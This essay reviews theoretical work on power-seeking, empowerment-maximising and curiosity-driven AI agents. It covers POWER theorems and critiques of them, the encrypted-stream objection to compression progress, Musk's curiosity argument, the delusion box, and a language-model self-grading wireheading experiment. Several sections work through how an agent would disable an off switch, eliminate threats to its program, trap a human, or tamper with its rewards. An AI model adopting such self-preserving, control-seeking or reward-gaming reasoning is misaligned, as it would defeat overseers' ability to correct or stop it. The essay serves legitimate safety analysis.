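Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also leave open when an agent seeking POWER would reduce the power of others.

### Two agents in one maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied that question in *Instrumental convergence*, using a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze of 31 cells. They gave both agents many random reward functions, with the human's rewards unrelated to the AI's. The human learned first, in an unchanging world, and its behaviour was then fixed. The AI then learned its best response to that behaviour. The researchers calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

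| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| They can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| They cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Unrelated goals were enough to produce conflict in all four cases. When the agents could no longer share a cell, conflict fell slightly for the short-sighted pair, because both agents lost options by standing next to each other and so both benefited from keeping apart. Conflict rose for the far-sighted pair. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. On a smaller 3 × 3 grid, the correlation rose to zero when the agents had identical rewards about one time in five and unrelated rewards otherwise.

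The set-up favours conflict because the human can't adapt to the AI and because the rewards depend on both agents' positions. Each time the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, agents that could pass through each other would have had nothing to compete over. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal and call for a more systematic study.

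In these experiments, POWER measures how useful a position is for other goals, and neither agent had control as a goal. An empowerment maximiser would have a more direct reason to stand at the mouth of that corridor, because standing there would let it decide whether the human gets out.

### An empowerment term in a variant of AIXI

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal agent would seek control for its own sake as well as for what it brings. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ. In the version they use, it also has a term that pushes this mixture towards the optimal policy π\*. They then show that a learned estimate of empowerment, like the one based on an inverse model, contains the same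 term:

$$\text{estimated empowerment} = I(A;S') - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the steps in the agent's horizon. As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence falls to zero and the estimate reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment, so that seeking power is partly an intrinsic drive.

The algebra supports a weaker conclusion, which is that the estimate equals the mutual information $I(A;S')$ when the divergence reaches zero. The mutual information itself need not have risen. An agent in a sealed cell could learn the optimal policy perfectly and still control nothing. The mutual information here is also only the agent's effective empowerment, which is zero if the agent always takes the same best action.

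The paper is purely theoretical. In its example, two regions offer the same immediate reward but different amounts of control, and an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the one with more control. Any agent whose designers have added an empowerment bonus has this preference, but the example doesn't show that AIXI already has such a bonus.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it gives much support to the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He argues that showing that agents would keep their options open falls far short of showing that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He gives the example that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter to him too. An AI might likewise have values that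 outweigh the usefulness of power.

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Someone who meets an old woman could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these actions would favour one of the last three, but that gives no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her. An agent's behaviour depends on which rewards its designers choose, and the theorem makes no assumptions about that choice.

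These objections are much weaker against an empowerment maximiser. Its designers have already chosen control as its goal, so it doesn't matter how many other reward functions would also favour control, and it has no other values to weigh against gaining it. Thorstad's reply to an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares is also weaker here. In that theorem, an agent strips resources from regions of the universe it doesn't care about. Thorstad points out that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, but the formula for empowerment has no such weight.

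Other parts of the critique do apply. Thorstad notes that an agent trained on a simple reward may develop a complicated set of internal aims, so training an agent on empowerment might not produce one that maximises it. The size of the threat still needs an argument, because even if an agent has a reason to control one person on a grid, it may not plan to take over the world. Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing another objective.

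Thorstad gives the example of Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single "off" state and is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either agents would see that its states are much alike, so counting states would predict their behaviour poorly, or designers could easily make dangerous agents harmless using Dreamland. An empowerment maximiser would go in. If all 25 two-step sequences of moves led to different states in Dreamland, its empowerment there would be 4.64 bits, compared with 3.70 on open ground. But if the agent knew that Dreamland ran on a computer that people could unplug, it would have a reason to secure the computer first.

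Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. On the grid, this gives the agent a reason to keep the person alive, since a dead person adds nothing to its empowerment and an obedient one adds 3.70 bits, but no reason to leave the person free.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis that they will but questions how much it can predict. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power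 can predict all of them.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, and an agent that likes only one should take the second. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can tell which option gives it more of the power it needs.

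This limit doesn't apply to an empowerment maximiser, because its goal is known and assigns every option a number. It would choose the first option, worth 0.152 bits, over the second, worth 0.133 bits.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It predicts less about agents with many rivals, because for them seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. An empowerment maximiser would not care about those other things, but it would still have to consider the risk of losing the control it had.

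### Short horizons, diminishing returns and cooperation

An agent that looks only two steps ahead has no reason to disable a switch that takes five steps to reach. Heavy discounting also weakens the incentive. Suppose an agent adds up its empowerment over successive two-step periods, with a one-in-ten chance in each period that somebody turns it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.5 per period, disabling the switch raises the total by 22 per cent. With a factor of 0.99, disabling it makes the total about 12 times as large. A short horizon, whether it comes from limited lookahead or heavy discounting, therefore protects people from the agent, but it also limits what the agent can do for them.

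The logarithm in empowerment makes the agent cautious about gambling for more outcomes. If a gamble would either double the agent's 13 outcomes or shut it down permanently, success would raise its empowerment from 3.70 to 4.70 bits, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 79 per cent. For an agent that already has a million outcomes, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. An agent with another goal may be more or less cautious, depending on how much that goal benefits from extra resources.

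Diminishing returns don't apply in the same way to control over separate people or things. The number of combined positions they can take is the product of the number each can take, so their bits add up. The hundredth obedient person adds as many bits as the first, provided that the agent has enough separate commands for all of them.

One agent can have control without taking it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Rivalry begins when people want different things and insist on them. On the grid, the person's final position can carry at most 3.70 bits, and the agent does not control whatever part of that depends on the person's own independent choices.

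Cooperation can still be the agent's best policy. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on whether attacking or cooperating has the higher expected utility. On the grid, an attack might win complete obedience, worth 7.40 bits in total, or end in shutdown, worth nothing. If the person ignores the agent, an attack is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 50 per cent, but if the person already does what the agent asks nine times in ten, the chance has to be above about 90 per cent.

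Helpful people therefore have some protection from an empowerment maximiser, as they do from agents with other goals. Shulman also suggests building systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy. That would work for an agent with a modest task, but an empowerment maximiser whose actions and horizon can expand has no fixed demand to satisfy. The protection also disappears as an agent grows more capable and its chance of success approaches certainty. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that calculates digits of π might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more without them.

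## What a highly capable curiosity maximiser might do

On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and applied the idea to music, caricature and jokes (The New Atlantis, 2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected from the audience. By his own account in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk, he agreed that science helps an agent compress its observations, but said it would help far more to build a device that encrypts a trivial stream of ones and zeros, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key.

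Yudkowsky remembers Schmidhuber proposing compression progress as the only goal an AI would need. The live report describes a talk about how human curiosity works, so the proposal about AI may be partly Yudkowsky's interpretation. His objection is still worth testing, because it concerns any very capable agent whose only goal is compression progress.

### A billion encrypted zeros

Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a random 256-bit key. To anyone without the key, the output of a good cipher looks like a billion coin tosses, so the agent needs about a billion bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the recording with the key and a short program that encrypts a billion zeros. The table allows 10,000 bits for the program and includes the key's 256 bits both before and after the key is revealed.

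| Recording of a billion binary digits | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted zeros, followed by the key | 1,000,000,256 | 10,256 | 999,990,000 |
| Sensor data, followed by a discovery that shortens them by 1 per cent | 1,000,000,000 | 990,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Zeros without encryption | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The agent gets a hundred times as much reward from the device as from the discovery. A scientific theory could yield as much reward as the device only by explaining almost every digit the sensors recorded, including the noise.

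Each key earns the agent a reward only once, because the agent could perfectly predict a second stream made with the same key. With a new key it earns another billion bits, and it can repeat this for as long as the device runs. The agent knows exactly how the device works and what every stream contains, but it still can't predict the next digit without the key. Schmidhuber's agents are supposed to stop earning reward from a pattern once they have learned it, but here they keep earning it because each stream depends on a random number they haven't seen before.

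By Herrmann and Schmidhuber's standard, a revealed key is about as interesting as an object can be, because its 256 bits let the agent compress a billion bits already in memory. Their rule of thumb about recent progress would also send the agent back to the device, where it has just succeeded.

### Hidden keys, slow searches and narrow inputs

The scheme fails if the agent's compressor has the key while the stream is arriving, because every digit is then predictable. The agent can easily prevent this with a hardware random number generator and a timer. In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor and the controller are separate, so the controller could even have the key, as long as the compressor didn't receive it too soon. The device differs from a delusion box because the stream, the cipher and the key are all real features of the world.

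A more serious objection concerns computing time. Moshe Looks of Google examined it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), using a version of the argument that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudorandom number generator expands a short random seed into a very long sequence, and the agent later looks up the seed. Looks shows that the reward depends on how the agent measures the cost of a compressor. For the billion zeros and the 256-bit key, the same reasoning gives three very different answers:

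| How the agent measures a compressor | Reward when the key appears |
|---|---|
| Size alone, however long it takes to run | About 0 |
| Size plus the logarithm of the running time | About 230 bits |
| Size, among compressors it can actually run | About a billion bits |

If only the size of the encoding counts, the agent doesn't need the key. A short program can store the first few hundred digits of the stream, try every possible key until one reproduces them, and then generate the rest. The stream therefore always had a short encoding, and revealing the key doesn't shorten it.

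Adding the logarithm of the running time, as Schmidhuber's fuller measure does, changes this only slightly. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys, at a few hundred steps each, adds about 264 bits to the measure. Generating the stream from a known key takes about a billion steps, which adds 30 bits. In Looks's own example, a seed of *n* bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ digits, and the gain is even smaller: roughly the logarithm of *n*, or about 5 bits for a sequence of a billion digits.

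In theory, either measure nearly removes the problem, but a real agent can only be rewarded for compressors that it has found and run, and no agent could run this search. *The whole universe can't search 500 bits* (Omohundro, 2014) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second. Even if each operation tested one key, such a computer would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ years to try them all, which is more than 200 million times the age of the universe. A quantum computer needs only about the square root of the number of trials, but the device could offset this by using a 512-bit key. Omohundro welcomes these limits because cryptographic barriers that people build today could still hold back a superintelligence, but the same limits mean that a superintelligence could hide a key from itself.

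It might find a mathematical weakness in the cipher instead. That would be a real discovery and would earn a large reward, but only once, and the agent would then do better with a stronger cipher. Looks accepts that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power, so the objection works for the agents that matter here.

The agent's inputs also limit how fast it can collect reward. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, the stream takes one second to arrive, so the agent collects at most about a billion bits of reward a second. The same limit applies to anything else the agent might observe. If storing a binary digit never takes more than one bit, the agent's lifetime reward can't exceed the number of digits it receives. The device comes within one part in four million of that maximum, so the agent has almost nothing to gain by observing something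 else.

It could still do some science. A 1 per cent discovery in ten years of old sensor records at the same bandwidth would earn it as much reward as five weeks of watching the device, and it could study the records while watching if it had spare computing power. But it would no longer have any reason to collect new records, because looking through a telescope would take time away from the device.

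An ideal agent that maximises information gain would have a much weaker incentive. The key is the only thing it doesn't know about a stream, so it can gain at most 256 bits from each stream, however long. Practical systems are more exposed because they often reward a drop in prediction error instead, and revealing the key would cause a huge drop.

Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that when people consider what a machine's goal would lead to, they think of results they would like, such as science and art, while the machine searches a much larger set of possibilities. Testing may not reveal the difference. An agent too weak to build the device would do real science in the laboratory, so until it became capable enough to do something else, its designers would have good evidence that it behaved well. He also warns against patching such a goal with prohibitions. If the designers banned ciphers,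 the agent could use a pseudorandom generator, or ask someone to send it locked archives and post the passwords later.

### Interesting to whom?

Rayhawk argued that an agent can make any amount of compression progress in a way that most people would find extremely dull. People do enjoy small versions of this, such as a detective story in which a name revealed in the last chapter explains the earlier clues. But few readers would want to read the same story a million times with a different murderer each time.

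Looks suggests weighting the reward by what the data are about, so that progress on a pseudorandom sequence would earn no reward, while progress on books or pictures of human faces would earn some. He thinks this is less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. It blocks the simplest version of the device, but somebody has to choose the weights, so the reward is no longer strictly intrinsic. The agent also has a reason to look for material that scores as a book or a face without being one. An obvious candidate is an encrypted picture of a face, with the key supplied later.

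Looks also doubts that people maximise compression progress, even when the subject interests them. People tend to discount future rewards hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gradually, so they are prone to take the quickest pleasure available and spoil the rest. He thinks they therefore prefer experiences that ration the pleasure for them, even when the total is smaller. An agent that maximised the total would be a poor guide to what people would choose.

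Designers could have a language model judge what is worth learning, since it is trained on a great deal of human opinion on the subject. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because the model predicts what a person would want to learn next, and an artificial system with different knowledge and a different way of learning may make progress on something else. They want a self-improving system to choose its own material without human filtering, including in fields that nobody has yet explored. Removing human filtering is a drawback for safety, because people checking what the system chose to study would notice if it spent all day on encrypted zeros.

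### Telescopes, experiments and the electricity supply

An agent that sat watching a small box of electronics might not be harmless, because its reward depends on bandwidth. A millionth receiver would be worth as much to it as the first, provided that it had the computing power to use them all. It would lose a billion bits per receiver for every second it was switched off. Because Schmidhuber's version doesn't discount later rewards, a maximiser would also have a reason to make its power supply last as long as possible.

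Agents with a more scientific kind of curiosity would want resources too, since computers, energy and better instruments help answer almost any question. Getting these resources could put an agent in direct competition with people. For example, an AI running an observatory could see fainter stars if nearby cities turned off their lights, and one studying farming could learn more by taking over fields than by reading about farming.

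Experiments create a further danger because an agent often learns most by disturbing what it studies. It could learn how a power grid fails by making it fail, or how a disease spreads by releasing it. Human researchers who could do such things mostly don't, because they care about the people affected and answer to ethics committees and the law. A reward for knowledge doesn't include concern for people, and it gives the agent a reason to obey the law only when breaking it would set back its research more than advance it.

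The size of this danger depends on what the agent is curious about. If designers rewarded it only for learning the structure of one protein, it would need a modest laboratory and would have little use for more once it had the answer. An agent with general curiosity would always have more to learn, and so would always have a use for more resources. It could still do well by cooperating with people for a long time, since they already build telescopes and laboratories and would probably give an AI scientist access to them. As with an empowerment maximiser, this incentive to cooperate weakens as the agent becomes able to take what it needs without much risk.

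### Musk's argument that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure. When he introduced his company xAI in 2023, he said it should build an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes his argument that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because people are much more interesting than their absence, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this approach to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good might turn into the opposite.

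Musk repeated the argument several times in 2026. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes a video clip in which he said that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI" and compared people with gas, dust and asteroids. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious system would value civilisation as a rich sample of evolution, according to a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expected a superintelligence to mark out a boundary around people and mostly leave them alone, much as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

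Musk doesn't present this as a guarantee. He had earlier put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and he didn't withdraw that estimate in a July 2026 interview described in *Elon Musk*, an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so developers should try to give it the right values. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary, thezvi (2026) credits him for admitting this but calls his ideas about AI's goals "confused at best". If Musk is right about control, the choice of goal matters even more, because nobody could correct a mistake.

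The trouble with his argument is that it compares people only with dust. An AI that finds people more interesting than dust has a reason not to turn Earth into another Mars, but a maximiser would compare them with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Suppose that watching a town gives the agent a million bits of compression progress a day in the first year, and half as much in each later year as it gets to know the residents. Over all time, the town would yield about 730 million bits. The agent would get that from the encrypting device in less than a second.

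### Schmidhuber on the risks of AI

Schmidhuber is relaxed about the risks, though not because he thinks curiosity makes machines safe. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview, he was asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out, and answered "Low for the next few months." He thought it highly probable that, at some point in the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to far beyond human intelligence within hours or days. He also thought that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because once somebody publishes a working recipe, many users will give such systems many different goals, and the goals that best help an AI to multiply and win resources will come to dominate. He expected the survivors to decide in hindsight which values were good.

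This view is a reason not to rely on an AI's curiosity to protect people. An AI that left land and energy to people because it found them interesting would have fewer resources than an AI that took the land and energy, so by Schmidhuber's own reasoning it would tend to lose to that AI.

He gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a gentler picture in *Die Menschheit ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres* ("Humanity is merely a stirrup-holder for something greater"). He said nobody wants to replace people, just as people did not replace ants, which still greatly outnumber them. He expects humans to stop dominating history and sees nothing terrible in that. When prominent researchers warned that AI might cause human extinction, he replied in FAZ's *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos* that hydrogen bombs could destroy civilisation within two hours without any AI, and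 that today's AI was harmless by comparison.

The comparison with bombs is about present systems, so it doesn't bear on what a far more capable one would do. The comparison with ants is more relevant, but only partly reassuring. Ants as a group have survived because they are tiny, live almost everywhere and need little that people want, but this doesn't protect a particular colony when somebody builds a road through it.

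### Fruit flies, simulations and the limits of training

Alexander agrees with Musk that it would be wrong to build one culture's morality into an AI, and he would welcome AIs that want to understand the universe, but he objects to relying on curiosity alone. He writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and let half of humanity flourish while using the other half as a control group. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, instead wants AIs that "really care about us" and compares the relationship to a mother's with her child, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). His approach is at least aimed at people's welfare, though nobody has yet shown how to produce such care reliably.

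Even an AI that began by studying happy people may eventually learn so much about them that studying something else becomes more rewarding. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes kept colonies of rats in ideal conditions to see what would happen, then gone back to crueller experiments once they found out.

Studying people directly may not be the most efficient way to learn about them, either. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles, and simulate the rest with little compute. If a crude simulation taught it enough, it would have no reason to run an accurate one. He predicts that it would scan everyone, dispose of the originals, and later take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He tells this partly as a joke, and it depends on guesses about the resources such research would need. The weaker claim, that leaving billions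 of people free is unlikely to be the most efficient method, is much harder to dispute.

His remaining argument is that developers couldn't make a maximally curious AI even if they wanted to. They would reward it for acts that looked curious and penalise it for acts that didn't, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Alexander gives several examples:

- The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. During training this would lead it to explore, but once powerful enough it might empty the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about it.
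- It might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't yet. It could then stop people from having children, who would only make the world more complicated.
- It might value complexity as information theory defines it. Random noise is more complex than people by that measure, so it might replace them with noise.

Alexander accepts that every developer faces this problem, whatever goal they choose. He thinks it is worse for curiosity because a curious AI is less useful for office work than an obedient one, so developers would get less practice at correcting it before it became powerful. The owner of an obedient AI could also order it to be as curious as possible and then order it to stop if it began to dissect people, whereas an AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.

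Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make both objections more briefly in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point to the chatbot Grok, which xAI had instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk tried rewriting the instructions and complained that the problem lay deeper in the model. The episode is good evidence that developers can't reliably steer a model by telling it to seek the truth, but weak evidence about what a truly curious AI would do, since Grok plainly wasn't one. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

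Musk's defenders need to answer both objections, because one of them applies whether or not training produces the intended curiosity. If it doesn't, the AI ends up with some other goal that nobody chose. If it does, the AI is dangerous for the reasons involving fruit flies and resources.

### What a defender can still answer

The encrypted stream shows that an apparently sensible definition of curiosity can have an absurd maximum, and Alexander suspects that most formal definitions do. This doesn't directly refute Musk, who has never offered a formula. A defender could reply that nobody needs to build an exact maximiser. People who enjoy puzzles don't spend their lives encrypting zeros, and a system trained on a wide range of real problems might develop a similarly broad taste for them. This hope is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that curiosity is safe at any level of capability,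 because safety would then depend on the details of the training.

A better reply to the claim that an information seeker would lose interest in living things is that they may keep supplying new puzzles, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect, which would give it a lasting reason to keep them around. Human societies, unlike rats in a cage, keep producing new languages, inventions and quarrels from one generation to the next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also think all general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually agree on what is interesting, though they warn against assuming that present models are close to that.

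A curiosity maximiser might also give up little by preserving people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would have almost as much energy if it left the planet alone. It could repeat most experiments on rock or gas elsewhere, but if it destroyed humanity, it could never recover whatever it had failed to record. An agent that didn't know what it would want to study in a million years would therefore have some reason to keep humanity. This uncertainty also partly answers the argument that the agent could study simulations instead, since a crude copy is a safe substitute only if the agent already knows which details it can leave out.

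This case is strongest for an AI that seeks information and is already spread across the solar system. Early on, all the AI's resources would be on Earth, where people need them too. An agent rewarded for compression progress could use even a billionth of the sunlight to power a great many encrypting devices. The argument also gives the AI a reason to keep people in existence, but not to let them live as they wish, much as chimpanzees in a reserve survive within limits that people set.

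Musk has since praised an idea that would address this gap more directly. In a December 2026 interview with the magazine *Tablet*, he recalled a suggestion made years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico that an AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, leaving people free to do what they want as long as they don't harm others. Its reward would come from people's options, whether or not it found those people interesting. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a later article under the same Chinese title, translates the interview.

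## Self-deception and fatal exploration

An agent that encrypts zeros and later shows itself the key still observes a real machine, but it could take a more direct shortcut by tampering with its own senses. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves and neglected food. Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of ideal agent would wirehead.

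### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program $d_t$ to the box. The world produces an observation $\hat o_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(\hat o_t).$$

The first program passes everything through unchanged, and the agent can leave it that way. The box represents any practical way for the agent to alter its observations or reward, such as taping a picture over a camera or reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

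Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box | What it still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Reports the maximum reward, 1, at every step | Everything except the true reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Displays those observations | Only what it chose to display |
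| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Displays something predictable | Only what it chose to display |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Tests it at most occasionally | The world |

The reward-seeker has to be fairly confident that the box exists before it will use it. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it starts using the box by the time its probability that the box exists rises above $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds for an average reward of 0.5. It can become as confident as it needs to by exploring.

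The goal-seeker will try to use the box on much weaker evidence that it exists. Suppose the agent's goal is to see a finished bridge through its camera, and the utility of reaching that goal halves with every step it takes. If building the bridge takes ten steps and using the box to display one takes three, the box gives 128 times as much utility. The agent will try to use the box even if the chance that it exists is only slightly above 1 in 128.

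A prediction-seeking agent makes prediction errors while it learns, and it makes more of them in a complicated world. The box lets it replace its observations with an endless series of zeros, which it can predict without error.

The knowledge-seeker would learn something from trying the box, because doing so would rule out any hypothesis without a box. Its remaining hypotheses would then all predict the same display, so watching it would rule out none of them. Orseau told Luke Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that an agent can't put new knowledge into its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it puts there. He suspected, without being certain, that no other non-trivial goal has this property. But he accepted that the 2011 agent's attraction to noise could count as self-delusion.

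Ring and Orseau did not consider empowerment, but an agent that measures its control by what it senses would be strongly drawn to the delusion box. On the open grid, two moves give it 3.70 bits of empowerment. A box that can display any of a million different images gives it 19.9 bits, because each program leads to a different observation. If its sensors can register only those million images, nothing it does in the real world can give it more.

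They present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", since not all have full proofs. A recent experiment, reported in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), shows the same incentive in language models. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, which amounts to giving the model a delusion box. Within 500 rounds on news summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its actual score stayed near 0.05. Llama's actual score was about 0.20 when an external measure set the reward.

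In a third condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grade didn't affect the reward. Their grades for summaries exceeded their real scores by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Removing the incentive therefore removed less than half of the inflation on summaries, but almost all of it on arithmetic and on judging film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the work. Mistral, for example, still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right. These models only had to write down a high number, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would look for a way to tamper with its reward.

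### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing could damage the agents, so they had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's program inside the world, where both the agent and its environment can read and change it. They also introduce a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 when its program matches the original and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's program can change only into a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of zero. An optimal reward-seeker makes the box report 1, so it receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact. This is the survival agent's utility function, and since the two agents also look equally far ahead, they behave identically. The argument covers agents that already know their environment, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent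 to come to behave the same way.

A reward-seeker with a delusion box therefore still has reason to act on the outside world, unlike an addict who has lost interest in everything else. Suppose it adds up its reward over the next million steps, and at each step somebody has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rewriting its program. It can expect about 10,000 more steps of full reward. If it removes the threat, it can expect a million. The task its designers had in mind no longer affects what it does, but it has a strong reason to stop anyone who can reach its computer from changing its program. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for an agent to reach a safe place in which to use the box.

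The range of the rewards also matters. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and a deleted agent counted as receiving 0, the agent could get nothing better from the box than from deletion, so it would have no reason to survive.

The prediction-seeker has to look at the real world to spot dangers, but it makes prediction errors whenever it looks. The survival agent, by contrast, may stop exploring. If it becomes confident enough that an action would delete its program for one step, it will never try that action again, even if the action later becomes safe and useful.

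The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because a simpleton would learn nothing. But it has to keep learning as well as survive. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that does what its designers specified.

That recommendation addresses self-deception and does not protect people, whom the specification leaves out. A reward-seeker with a perfectly secure box would have no more use for the outside world, whereas a knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of it. The knowledge-seeker has the same reasons as any other very capable curious agent to run harmful experiments and resist being switched off, and because it is indifferent to the box, it would do these things in the real world rather than an imaginary one.

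### Utility computed on a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted a way to avoid self-deception that would also work for other goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts with an everyday example. Hibbard cares about the happiness of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is a film.

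An agent can work the same way if it calculates utility in two steps. It first learns a model $q$ of the world from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from what the model implies about the hidden state of the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h,z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of those hidden states. The agent's actions have to be part of $h$, because otherwise it could not tell that a strange observation came from its own use of the box.

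In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then is randomly set to true or false. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it observes the variable, it can predict three of every four steps with certainty and must guess the other, so it averages 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to alter its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations, rather than the variable itself, could use the box to make every prediction match and average 1.

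The reason generalises to some extent. An agent of this kind does best when it is sure what state the world is in, and in a partly random world it must keep looking to stay sure. If the world were completely predictable, the agent could stop looking once it had learned the rules. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way.

The method also needs designers to describe what they care about before the agent has a model. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent must find what corresponds to John Smith and his health in its learned model, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. The method can also fail through a simpler mistake, such as misidentifying an object. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and using it to dry his hair.

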